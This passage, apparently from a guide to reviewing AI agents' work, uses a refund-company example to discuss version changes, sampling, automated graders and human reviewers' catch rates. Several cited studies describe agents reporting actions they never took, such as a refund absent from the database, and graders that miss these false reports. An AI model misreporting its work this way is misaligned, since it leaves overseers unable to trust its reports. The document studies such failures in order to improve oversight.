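|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A fault in clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | The agent forgot why it had taken earlier steps |
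| An instruction to write shorter texts | 16 to 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from normal variation, and its own tests didn't initially reproduce the problems. The fault in clearing old reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The instruction about length had passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

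InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 also looked like normal variation at first. One of them affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, according to the company's notice, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). A customer that had measured its own error rate every week would have had a baseline for judging whether its results had worsened.

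### Changes that nobody announces

A company may not know that its model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes a fixed model version, which usually has a date in its name, from an alias, a general name that the provider can point to newer versions. DeepSeek used the alias "deepseek-chat" for several successive models. All nine providers in the study offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of the version each alias currently pointed to.

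The refund company should therefore request a fixed version and record its name in the log of every case. Even with a fixed version, providers can change safety filters or how they route requests, and none of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in use was the one in its published evaluations.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) present a cheap way to look for such changes. Their program sends one letter to a model every hour and records the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests something has changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

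Over more than four months, the team monitored 189 model services from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year of observation. Of these, 34 were in models with public weights, and none were in the 19 OpenAI services. No provider confirmed a change. The method works only on services that reveal token probabilities, and 23% of those the team could reach through a large marketplace did. It also can't show whether a change affects refunds, so an alarm should lead to extra reviews rather than a stop.

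Reports of unannounced changes need careful reading. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and describes this as a change without a new version. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the original study deliberately compared two different versions. The drop is good evidence that updates can break a workflow, but not that this update was unannounced.

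### Events that reset the schedule

After some changes, the company should return to heavier review without waiting for an alarm.

| Event | What can go wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Cases the old version handled correctly now fail | Replay stored cases, then review the first 400 live cases |
| Changed prompt, tool or data source | A small edit affects unrelated steps | The same |
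| New kind of case | The agent has no record with it | Separate stratum with full review at first |
| Policy change | The agent applies the old rule | Correct the stored answers, then review all cases under the new rule for the first few days |
| Suspected change by the provider | Unknown | Review 200 extra random cases |
| New reviewers or a new form | The recorded error rate changes although the agent hasn't | Judge some old cases again with the new form or reviewers |

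The first 400 cases are one day's output and cost $1,600 to review. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors would record about 3 if the error rate is still 1% and 16 if it has risen to 5%. With an alarm set at nine recorded errors, the chance of a false alarm would be less than 1% and the chance of detecting the rise would be about 98%.

For the replay, *RADE* (2026) recommends a permanent set of test cases and a fresh set for every update. It also proposes measuring the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose a different type of outcome. For a refund agent, the outcomes might be to pay, refuse, ask or escalate. If the two versions choose different outcomes in 12 of 200 stored cases, the share is 6%, and a person reads those 12.

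This measure doesn't count cases where both versions pay but choose different amounts, so the company also has to compare the amounts with the correct ones. Because an agent can vary from run to run, the company should replay the old version twice. If those two runs differ in 10 of the 200 cases, a difference of 12 between the old and new versions is unremarkable.

Sources disagree about how strict a reset should be. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model version changes until it passes validation again, with no exceptions for the two highest-risk groups of agents. AWS's *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes into three levels. Minor changes to a prompt's wording need only automated tests, new tools also need a colleague's review, and new models need both of these plus approval from a technical lead and a business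 owner.

AWS warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies, which is a good reason for having levels of approval. It puts minor wording changes in the lowest level on the grounds that they can't materially alter behaviour, but Anthropic's two-sentence instruction about length suggests that small edits can. A company should at least replay its stored cases before treating a prompt edit as minor.

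A gradual rollout limits the damage from any of these changes. If the refund company sends only 10% of cases to the new version in the first week and reviews all 200 of them, a 5% error rate causes about 10 wrong refunds instead of 100. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for changes that might make its agent less capable.

### When a sample fails

Suppose the refund company's alarm goes off on the Thursday after the update, when reviewers have found four errors in 80 cases. A second person should confirm the errors the same day. Meanwhile, the company holds payments that haven't gone out, or at least those in cases that resemble the four with errors.

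Three of the four errors concern sale goods. The log shows that Monday's update changed the policy search, which now returns last year's rule for these goods. The company can restore the old search at once. AWS recommends automatically restoring the previous version when quality falls below a set threshold, and testing this procedure every quarter. Restoring the old version protects later cases but doesn't correct refunds the agent has already paid.

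The next task is to review the rest of the batch. Under the Department of Defense standard, if a batch reaches its error limit before it is complete, the inspector rejects the part already produced, and a new batch begins only after someone has found and corrected the cause. For the refund company, the part already produced is the 1,600 cases since Monday, which would cost $6,400 to review in full.

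Knowing the cause of the errors can make this much cheaper. If sale goods make up 4% of cases and the agent got them all wrong, they account for 64 cases since Monday and about 80% of the errors, and reviewing them costs $256. In a similar example from Prove AI, three wrong invoices in a sample of 200 all come from one supplier's layout. Reviewing that supplier's invoices would find the rest immediately, while a larger random sample would be only a little better at finding them. The company should still take another random sample of the remaining cases, since the fourth error shows that sale goods weren't the only problem.

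After a failed sample, reviewers also have to check output from before the current batch. tianpan.co recommends checking the workflow's recent output even if it has already taken effect. Reviewers may be able to start from the last update in the log, but the error didn't necessarily begin then. If the error is consistent, three sale cases from each earlier day would probably be enough to find the first bad day. If it is intermittent and raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, they would need a much larger sample from each period.

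The company then corrects the cases it has found, by paying customers who received too little and deciding whether to recover overpayments. It records each correction so that nobody pays the difference twice.

Finally, the company turns several of the failed cases, with their correct answers, into permanent tests that it runs before every update. It should first run them on the faulty version to confirm that they fail. One run is enough if the error is consistent, but an error that occurs in 5% of runs needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. After the repair, the company treats the agent as newly changed and reviews all of the next 400 cases.

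## Which outputs to pick, and what automated graders add

Under routine sampling, reviewers check only a small share of the agent's outputs, so the company also has to decide which ones. *Random selection* gives every output the same chance of review. *Stratified selection* divides the outputs into groups and draws a random sample from each. *Risk-directed selection* picks the outputs that are most likely to be wrong, or those where an error would do the most harm.

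As the earlier refund example showed, a random sample is better for estimating the error rate, and flagged cases are better for finding errors. A stratified sample can do some of both. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, used one to check whether its automated graders, which are language models that score another model's output, agreed with people. The team drew 240 of 1,440 agent outputs, spread equally over four levels of difficulty. Within each level, the team included outputs from every range of automatic scores that occurred. They kept outputs with a score of zero because a grader's mistake matters most there.

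### Weighting an unequal sample

Suppose a program flags 200 of the week's 2,000 refunds as doubtful, for instance because a tool call failed or the customer has made several earlier claims. If 12% of the flagged refunds and 1% of the other 1,800 are wrong, there are 24 + 18 = 42 errors, and the true error rate is 2.1%.

Reviewers read 100 random cases from each group. If they miss nothing, they find about 12 errors among the flagged cases and 1 among the unflagged ones. Dividing 13 errors by 200 reviews gives 6.5%, three times the true rate, because half the sample comes from a group that makes up only a tenth of all cases. To correct this, the company multiplies each group's error rate by the group's share of all cases:

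0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.1%

Each reviewed flagged case represents 2 cases, and each reviewed unflagged case represents 18. For more complicated selections, the company likewise counts each reviewed output as 1 divided by its chance of selection. This works only if every output had some chance of selection and the company knows that chance.

Because of the heavy weights, each error found in the unflagged sample adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is 1.2% if reviewers find no errors there and 3.0% if they find two.

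The table compares several ways to divide 200 reviews, again assuming that reviewers miss nothing.

| Flagged cases reviewed | Unflagged cases reviewed | Errors found on average | Standard error of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 (simple random sample) | About 180 | 4.2 | 1.0 points |
| 20 (in proportion to size) | 180 | 4.2 | 0.9 points |
| 50 | 150 | 7.5 | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 100 | 13 | 0.9 points |
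| 150 | 50 | 18.5 | 1.3 points |
| 200 | 0 | 24 | No estimate possible |

Reviewing 100 cases from each group finds three times as many errors as a simple random sample and estimates the error rate slightly better. The equal split works here because the flagged group is small but contains more than half the errors.

Reviewing equal numbers of outputs from each group can also give poor estimates. In the exam-question study described earlier, Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when they sampled equally from each group and 2.46 points when they sampled in proportion to group size. Most answers were in the high-confidence group, so the equal split used too many labels on small groups that hardly affected the total. The best possible split, which requires knowing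 in advance how much the results vary within each group, reduced the error only to 2.41 points. Proportional sampling is therefore a sensible default until a company knows where its errors are.

### Why some unflagged cases always need review

Reviewers who checked only flagged refunds could not find 18 of the 42 errors. They would also miss any change in the error rate among unflagged refunds. If an update raised that rate from 1% to 4%, the agent would make 54 more errors a week, costing $10,800. A random sample of 100 unflagged refunds would then contain about 4 errors instead of 1.

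Flags usually reflect errors that somebody has already thought of. If the agent applies last year's rule to sale goods, for example, no tool call fails and the customer may have no earlier claims, so the case may go unflagged.

The company also needs to review unflagged cases to find out what share of errors its flags pick out. In the example, they pick out 24 of the 42 errors, or 57%, but one week's sample measures this share very poorly. Reviewers find 12 errors in 100 flagged cases, which gives an estimated 24 in the whole flagged group. The estimated share is then 100% if they find no errors in the unflagged sample, 57% if they find one, and 40% if they find two. The company should therefore combine several weeks of results.

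*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a program that searched agents' logs for violations. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged logs. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the share of violations the program caught had wide confidence intervals.

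### Errors left among the unreviewed outputs

If p is the overall error rate, R the share of all errors that the selection picks for review, and b the share of outputs reviewed, then

error rate among unreviewed outputs = p·(1 − R)/(1 − b)

The numerator is the share of errors not selected for review, and the denominator is the share of outputs not selected. With random selection, R equals b on average, so the unreviewed outputs have the same error rate as the full set. If the refund company reviews all 200 flagged cases, b is 10% and R is 57%, so the error rate among the remaining cases is 2.1% × 0.43/0.9, or 1.0%. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error in the cases they open, so it leaves out any they miss.

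In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) prove this formula and apply it to three small open models that solved mathematics problems. Each model also judged whether its own answers were correct, and the researchers ranked the answers by the probability the model gave to "yes". Reviewing the 5% of answers with the lowest probabilities would have found between 8% and 31% of the errors, depending on the model and the set of problems, compared with 5% for a random sample of the same size.

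Even a good ranking can find only a small share of the errors when the error rate is much higher than the share of answers reviewed. The 8% came from a model that got 49% of its answers wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers could find at most about 10% of the errors. In general, the share of errors found (R) can't exceed the share of answers reviewed divided by the error rate (b/p).

Gulati and Wunder also trained a small classifier on the models' internal activity as the models judged the answers. With 5% of answers reviewed, the classifier found more errors than the models' own scores in all six tests. For Gemma 3, which got 6.1% of the easier problems wrong, the share of errors found rose from 26% to 49%. This cut the error rate among unreviewed answers from 4.7% to 3.3%. But a company that rents a model usually can't read its internal activity. The classifier also did worse when it was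 trained on one set of problems and used on the other, under somewhat different settings. In five of six such tests, the model's own score ranked the answers better. A company should therefore retest any risk score after changing the agent or the work it does.

### The agent's confidence as a guide

Reviewers can easily get a risk score by asking an agent how sure it is, but the number is rarely a reliable probability. On an exam with text and images, Choi and colleagues found that all eight models overestimated their accuracy on average, one of them by almost 60 percentage points. Even Claude Sonnet 5 was too confident by 10 points.

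Agents show the same tendency. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, and suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already chosen. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents that assessed a finished solution were less well calibrated than agents that predicted their success before starting.

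A score can still be useful for choosing cases if wrong outputs tend to get lower scores than correct ones. A well-calibrated score can also be useless for choosing cases, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. If the refund agent is right 97% of the time and reports 97% confidence in every case, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reviewer decide which case to open. The company should use confidence to rank or group cases and have reviewers measure the error rate in each group.

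*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the best way to pick outputs depends on the purpose. The study compared different methods of picking 200 labels to check from DistilBERT, a small older model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Random samples contained about 16 to 23 wrong labels. The two methods that found the most errors, both guided by the model's uncertainty, found about 70 to 85. But random sampling was among the best methods for estimating the model's accuracy, while one of those two was among the worst.

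In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) repeated such comparisons with 17 models that classify program code. Uncertainty measures again helped find failures early, and measures based on the models' internal representation of the code gave more reliable accuracy estimates. Results varied considerably between tasks and models, so a company can't assume a method that works for invoices will work for refunds.

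### Ranking by the value of a review

An output that is less likely to be wrong can be more worth reviewing if an error in it would lose more money. A $30 refund with a 20% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $6, while a $900 refund with a 5% chance has an expected loss of $45. A company can extend the earlier break-even calculation to individual cases by ranking them on the expected loss a review would prevent, divided by the cost of the review.

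In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) also rank outputs by how easy they are to correct. They constructed 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, 360 of them wrong, and assumed that a reviewer could read 144 (20%). Ranking by risk alone left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, compared with 80% for random selection. No ranking could have done better, because 144 answers are only 40% of 360.

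Both rankings left the same share unreviewed, but the combined ranking selected about 102 errors with a clear correction in the evidence, while the risk ranking selected about 43. For example, a wrong figure is easy to replace if the right one is in the cited table, but an overstated claim may need a complete rewrite.

The combined ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. In the run that Park and colleagues break down by error type, the reviewer would have seen almost all the wrong figures but none of the overstated claims. The researchers chose the values for seriousness and ease of correction themselves, and their main measure counted a stopped error only if the reviewer could correct it immediately. For refunds, stopping a doubtful payment prevents the loss even if nobody yet knows the right amount, so ease of correction should count for much less.

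### What automated graders catch and miss

An automated grader can compare an output, and sometimes the agent's log, with written criteria. It can therefore flag a case because of its content, such as a reason for refusal that contradicts the policy.

The grader for MBABench-2.0, the financial spreadsheet benchmark, is among the better-tested ones. Poeltl and colleagues had experts check 1,152 of its decisions on 12 real workbooks. It was right 96.4% of the time but missed 11.1% of the violations. It missed only 3.4% on workbooks where the task authors had planted one clear violation. A company that tests a grader only with planted errors may therefore overestimate how many real errors it catches.

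Graders can be much worse at noticing that an agent hasn't done what it reports. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service runs in which agents sometimes reported actions they hadn't taken, such as a $686 refund that didn't exist in the database. Such false reports made up nearly half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks. Five models were each given several sets of instructions for telling these runs from successful ones, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The graders tended to take confident closing messages as evidence of success.

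Simple classifiers that counted words and phrases scored 0.83 on tasks they hadn't seen in training. For the same number of human reviews, they found four to eight times as many false reports as the best grader did. But they need past runs with known outcomes for training. For a refund, ordinary code can check more directly by comparing the promised amount with the payment record.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) compared graders that read only the agent's final reply with graders that checked every step. Only the second kind can detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged. The study also tested a set of fixed rules, which caught every fault of four types and none of two others. A rule added later caught all 50 cases in which the agent used the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that had passed the study's check.

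Rules and graders together can catch more faults than either alone. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in the logs of agents that handled clinical tasks. A rule-based checker found 71% of the faults, a majority vote of graders found 87%, and the two together found 97%. The benchmark's original grader found 91%, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Because the faults were planted, detection in ordinary work may be lower.

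A grader may also record an error that never reaches a person. *Catching One in Five*, the study of a food-ordering agent whose automatic check reported no defects, traces the failure to the design of the check. The grader could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization. It wrote 125 notes about suspected faults in 220 conversations. Of these, 114 concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart, and the system filed 113 of those under tone of voice. No score could trigger the alarm, which responded only to technical failures and a few fixed checks. The refund company can avoid this by giving the grader the error codes from the company's review form and testing whether a planted error reaches a person.

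A grader's measured accuracy also depends on the cases used to test it. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested a program that looked for unsupported claims in chatbot replies. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found, was 0.67 on a sample weighted towards difficult replies and 0.92 on a balanced one. In the balanced sample, its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on how the user phrased the request. Each rate is based on few replies, and the reference labels came from another language model, so the differences are uncertain.

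If false alarms do vary this way, comparisons between two agents can be misleading. Suppose a new version of the refund agent writes clearer case notes, and the grader's false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 3%. The share of flagged cases then drops by about two points, even though the agent makes as many errors as before.

### Using a grader to estimate the error rate

An automated grader can score thousands of outputs at low cost, so it might reduce how many human reviews are needed to estimate the error rate. Two statistical studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about this.

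Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's exam answers, which gives 56 pairs of answering model and grader. They used human labels only to measure each grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate for the Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier. Using the grader reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs on the text exam, and in none on the exam with images.

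An accurate grader did not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy directly. The best pair of grader and model needed about 31% fewer labels than direct estimation. Six pairs needed fewer labels, but after including the cost of running the grader, each saved money only if the price of a human label was above a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair. At the refund company's $4 per review, four of the six would save money.

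Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, reaches a more favourable result with a two-stage design. A grader rates every output, and people also rate a random part of them. The method predicts the human rating of each output from the grader's rating, then uses the human ratings to correct the average prediction. The saving depends on r², the share of the variation in human ratings that the grader's ratings explain. To match the precision of n* human ratings with N automated ones, the company needs

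n = N/(1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − r²))

human ratings. If the grader explains 70% of the variation, 65 human ratings and 2,000 automated ones match 200 human ratings. More automated ratings can't reduce the number below n*·(1 − r²), which is 60 in this example.

The results differ mainly because the methods use human labels differently. Choi and colleagues use them only to calibrate the grader, so uncertainty about its mistakes carries over into the estimate. If the grader accepts wrong answers almost as often as correct ones, correcting for its mistakes involves dividing by a small number, which magnifies that uncertainty. In Kim's design, the human ratings measure quality directly, and the grader only reduces chance variation. With a useless grader, the company needs as many human ratings as it would without one.

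*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, for any imperfect grader and large enough samples, calibration alone is less precise than a simple method that also uses the human labels directly. It also compares the methods on people's choices between two chatbots' answers, with human labels for 10% of the data. The confidence intervals for the share of people who preferred one chatbot were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with calibration alone, and 27 to 30 points wide with the best methods that also used the labels directly.

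Choi and colleagues measured real graders, but on multiple-choice questions, which have one correct answer and no documents or actions to check. Kim assumed the 70% figure for a calculation, so a company has to measure it for its own grader. A small pilot can easily overestimate it. If the true figure were 24%, the 65 human ratings in Kim's example would be worth about 85 ratings, not 200.

Kim also shows that people should rate a larger share of the kinds of output where the grader predicts human judgment poorly. In Kim's examples, this reduces the number of human ratings by at most 13% compared with reviewing every kind at the same rate.

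### When errors are rare

A grader explains much less of the variation when few outputs are wrong. Suppose the refund agent's error rate is 3%, and a grader flags 80% of the errors and 5% of the correct cases. A week of 2,000 cases would give the following results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Correct refunds | 97 | 1,843 | 1,940 |
| Total | 145 | 1,855 | 2,000 |

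The grader is right in 1,891 cases, or about 95%. A grader that never flagged anything would be right in 97%, so accuracy is a poor measure here. For a grader that only passes or flags outputs, the share of the variation it explains is

r² = p(1 − p)(catch rate − false-alarm rate)²/(f(1 − f))

where f is the share of outputs flagged, 7.25% in this case. The result is about 24%, because two out of three flags are false alarms. At least 76% of the human reviews are therefore still necessary for the same precision. With 2,000 automated ratings, the company needs about 155 human reviews instead of 200. This saves $180 a week, so the grader pays for itself as a measuring tool only if it costs less than 9 cents per case.

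If the company used its reviews only to calibrate this grader, it would need about 610 of them to estimate the error rate as precisely as a random sample of 200 would, even with unlimited automated ratings. Most of the reviews would go towards measuring the false-alarm rate, because an error of one percentage point in that rate shifts the estimated error rate by about 1.3 points.

The same grader is very good at choosing cases for review. One in three flagged cases is wrong, well above the break-even rate of 2.5%, compared with 0.65% of unflagged cases. Reviewing all 145 flagged cases costs $580. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in them, about 22 of the 60 total errors remain uncaught, at a cost of $4,320. The total is $4,900 before the cost of the grader, compared with $10,400 for full review. Reviewing another 100 random unflagged cases to check that the grader still works brings the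 total to about $5,200.

The conclusion doesn't depend on a very good grader. If the grader flagged only 40% of errors, reviewing its flags would cost about $8,600 a week, including the cost of errors that escaped review, which is still less than full review. But the company would need the random sample to know what share of errors the grader was flagging.

### Scoring every output

Software vendors argue that companies should score every output automatically instead of reviewing a sample. In *The Tokenomics of Trust*, a blog post from the software company Splunk, Lacey writes that many teams check 10% of their AI's work or less because grading with a large model costs nearly as much as running the system being checked. A sample that small usually misses the rare runs that do the most damage. Splunk sells small grading models that it says cost about 97% less than the largest models. These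 small models are also fast enough to block an output before it takes effect.

Lacey is right about rare errors, as the earlier calculation for critical refund errors showed. But scoring every case only reduces chance variation. It doesn't correct a grader's systematic mistakes, such as missing errors it can't recognize. The post gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate for Splunk's models.

Full automatic scoring is more useful for noticing changes. If the refund agent's error rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the grader in the example would flag about 190 cases a week instead of 145, an increase of nearly four times the normal random variation. In a random sample of 200 human reviews, errors would rise from 6 to 12, an increase of about two and a half times the normal variation. A jump in flags can also come from a change in the grader or the mix of cases, so a person has to check some of the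 flagged cases before the company blames the agent.

A survey reported by the technology news site VentureBeat suggests that companies have become less willing to rely on automated checks alone (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organizations used autonomous agents already allowed some changes to live systems based on automated evaluation alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

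Among August respondents whose organizations tested AI before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed.

The August survey had only 140 respondents, and each survey used a different group of volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members. The August group included more people with the final say on AI purchases, but the figure also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%. The question was about changes to live software systems, so the answers don't show how many companies let agents settle refunds or write reports without human review.

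## How many errors reviewers miss

The refund example assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the cases they read. Chohlas-Wood, who simulated reviews of food benefit payments, also assumed that caseworkers would correct 80% of the real errors an AI system flagged. In that simulation, if caseworkers reviewed only flagged cases, raising the correction rate from 60% to 100% would increase the number of jurisdictions that reach their error target from 17 to 21. In experiments, people have mostly caught well under 80% of the errors in AI work.

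### Measured catch rates

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers saw AI-written assertions, lines of code that specify what a correct result must look like. Half of the assertions were wrong.

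In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers that an agent had found on the web, half of which were wrong.

| Study | What people checked | Errors caught | Correct work rejected |
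|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with a hidden defect | 28 of 71 (39%) | Not applicable |
| *EduPanel* | Ratings of teaching videos | 44% | 10% |
| Kaufman and Murali | Assertions about code | 49% | 26% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers from web research | 13 of 24 (54%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |

The first row shows how many defects participants fixed. The counts in the last row follow from the study's reported averages and apply to the agent's usual display.

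If refund reviewers caught only 40% of errors, the break-even rate would double to 5%, well above the agent's 3% error rate.

Catch rates also vary widely within a single study. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. The *EduPanel* experts caught 29% of the planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four.

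Reviewers' confidence is a poor indicator of whether they have missed something. When participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. In 65 of the 71 attempts, they went beyond the required automatic test, but often with a check that couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five attempts, participants produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

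Human review can work much better. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. Errors were so common in these notes that reviewers had good reason to look closely.

None of the four experiments in the table tested experienced staff who checked routine cases with a form. Such staff might catch more errors because they know the policy and which records to open. But in three of the experiments, at least half of the work contained errors, and the participants knew they were in a study. Both probably made them more alert than someone who reads mostly correct refunds every day.

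### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of this bias. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

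| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the image, so they could have judged it without the suggestion. The figures only approximate catch rates, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category and then choose another wrong one. In a second experiment, 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which cites that experiment, adds that people defer to the machine more when its answer is harder to verify.

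Reviewers can also miss errors in documents. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a filing cited court cases that didn't exist. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the invented cases in an order that an appeal court later overturned.

Task design can make people more likely to accept errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who did not. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation.

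A refund form can create the same problem if reviewers can pass a case with one click but must enter an error code, a severity level and a correction to fail it. The company can reduce this difference in effort by having reviewers enter the correct amount for every case and leaving the corrections to someone else.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues documented it in 2005 and 2007 in visual-search experiments, where people look for a target in an image, much as airport luggage screeners do.

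*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, even though they knew in advance how common cancerous cells would be. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms.

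These results only partly apply to business documents. A cell image contains all the evidence the student needs, but a refund reviewer who doesn't open the payment history can miss a double payment, however common double payments are. Still, a reviewer who expects no errors may open fewer records or settle for weaker evidence. Reviewers probably also miss a larger share of errors in documents when errors are rare, but these experiments don't show how much larger. They also didn't test anything as rare as the refund agent's errors, which occur at a rate of 3%.

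If the effect carries over, the catch rate falls as the agent improves. Suppose the agent's error rate drops from 3% to 1% and the catch rate drops from 80% to 50%. Reviewers would record errors in 0.5% of cases. Dividing that figure by the old catch rate would give an estimated error rate of about 0.6%, well below the true 1%. The company therefore has to measure the catch rate again after a large change in the error rate.

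### Attention over time

Reviewers may also become less careful as a session goes on or as their trust in the agent grows. In a small pilot study, Kaufman and Murali found that programmers began to lose attention after ten items, so they limited each participant to ten in a session of 45 to 60 minutes. A refund reviewer who spends 6 minutes per case finishes ten cases in an hour.

One person told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview before their experiment, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The experiment gives some support for this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came directly after one in which the agent had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. But the second group had only six people, and the tasks differed.

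In the same experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen which of their earlier solutions had failed. Feedback and practice may have outweighed any loss of attention from fatigue.

A company can check its own records for reviewer fatigue if software presents random cases in random order, because the true error rate is then about the same throughout the day. If, over many weeks, reviewers record errors in 3% of the first cases of the day and 1% of the last, fading attention is a likely cause.

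### Code changes without a recorded review

A catch rate applies only to work that somebody reads. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), the source of the tianpan.co figure cited earlier, examined 33,596 code changes that agents had proposed to popular open-source projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of the changes. Of those with a review, 59% had only other agents as reviewers, 10% had only people, and 31% had both. People visibly took part in reviewing 16% of all the changes.

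A missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a project's maintainer can read a change and approve it without comment. In projects that received changes from both agents and people, 71% of the agents' changes had a recorded review, compared with 65% of the people's. In each group, a person took part in the recorded review of about 30% of all changes. The study therefore doesn't show that people neglect agents' work in particular.

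About 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with 1.6% of their comments on other people's changes. Counting comments can therefore overstate how much of an agent's work people have evaluated.

Practice may also have changed since Duma and colleagues collected their data. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked only at changes that projects had accepted. In mid-2025, over 50% of agents' changes had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the share for people's changes, which was steady at about 14%. But in 40% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had set the agent to work. If that counts as independent review, agents' changes get more of it than people's do, and otherwise they get less.

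### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

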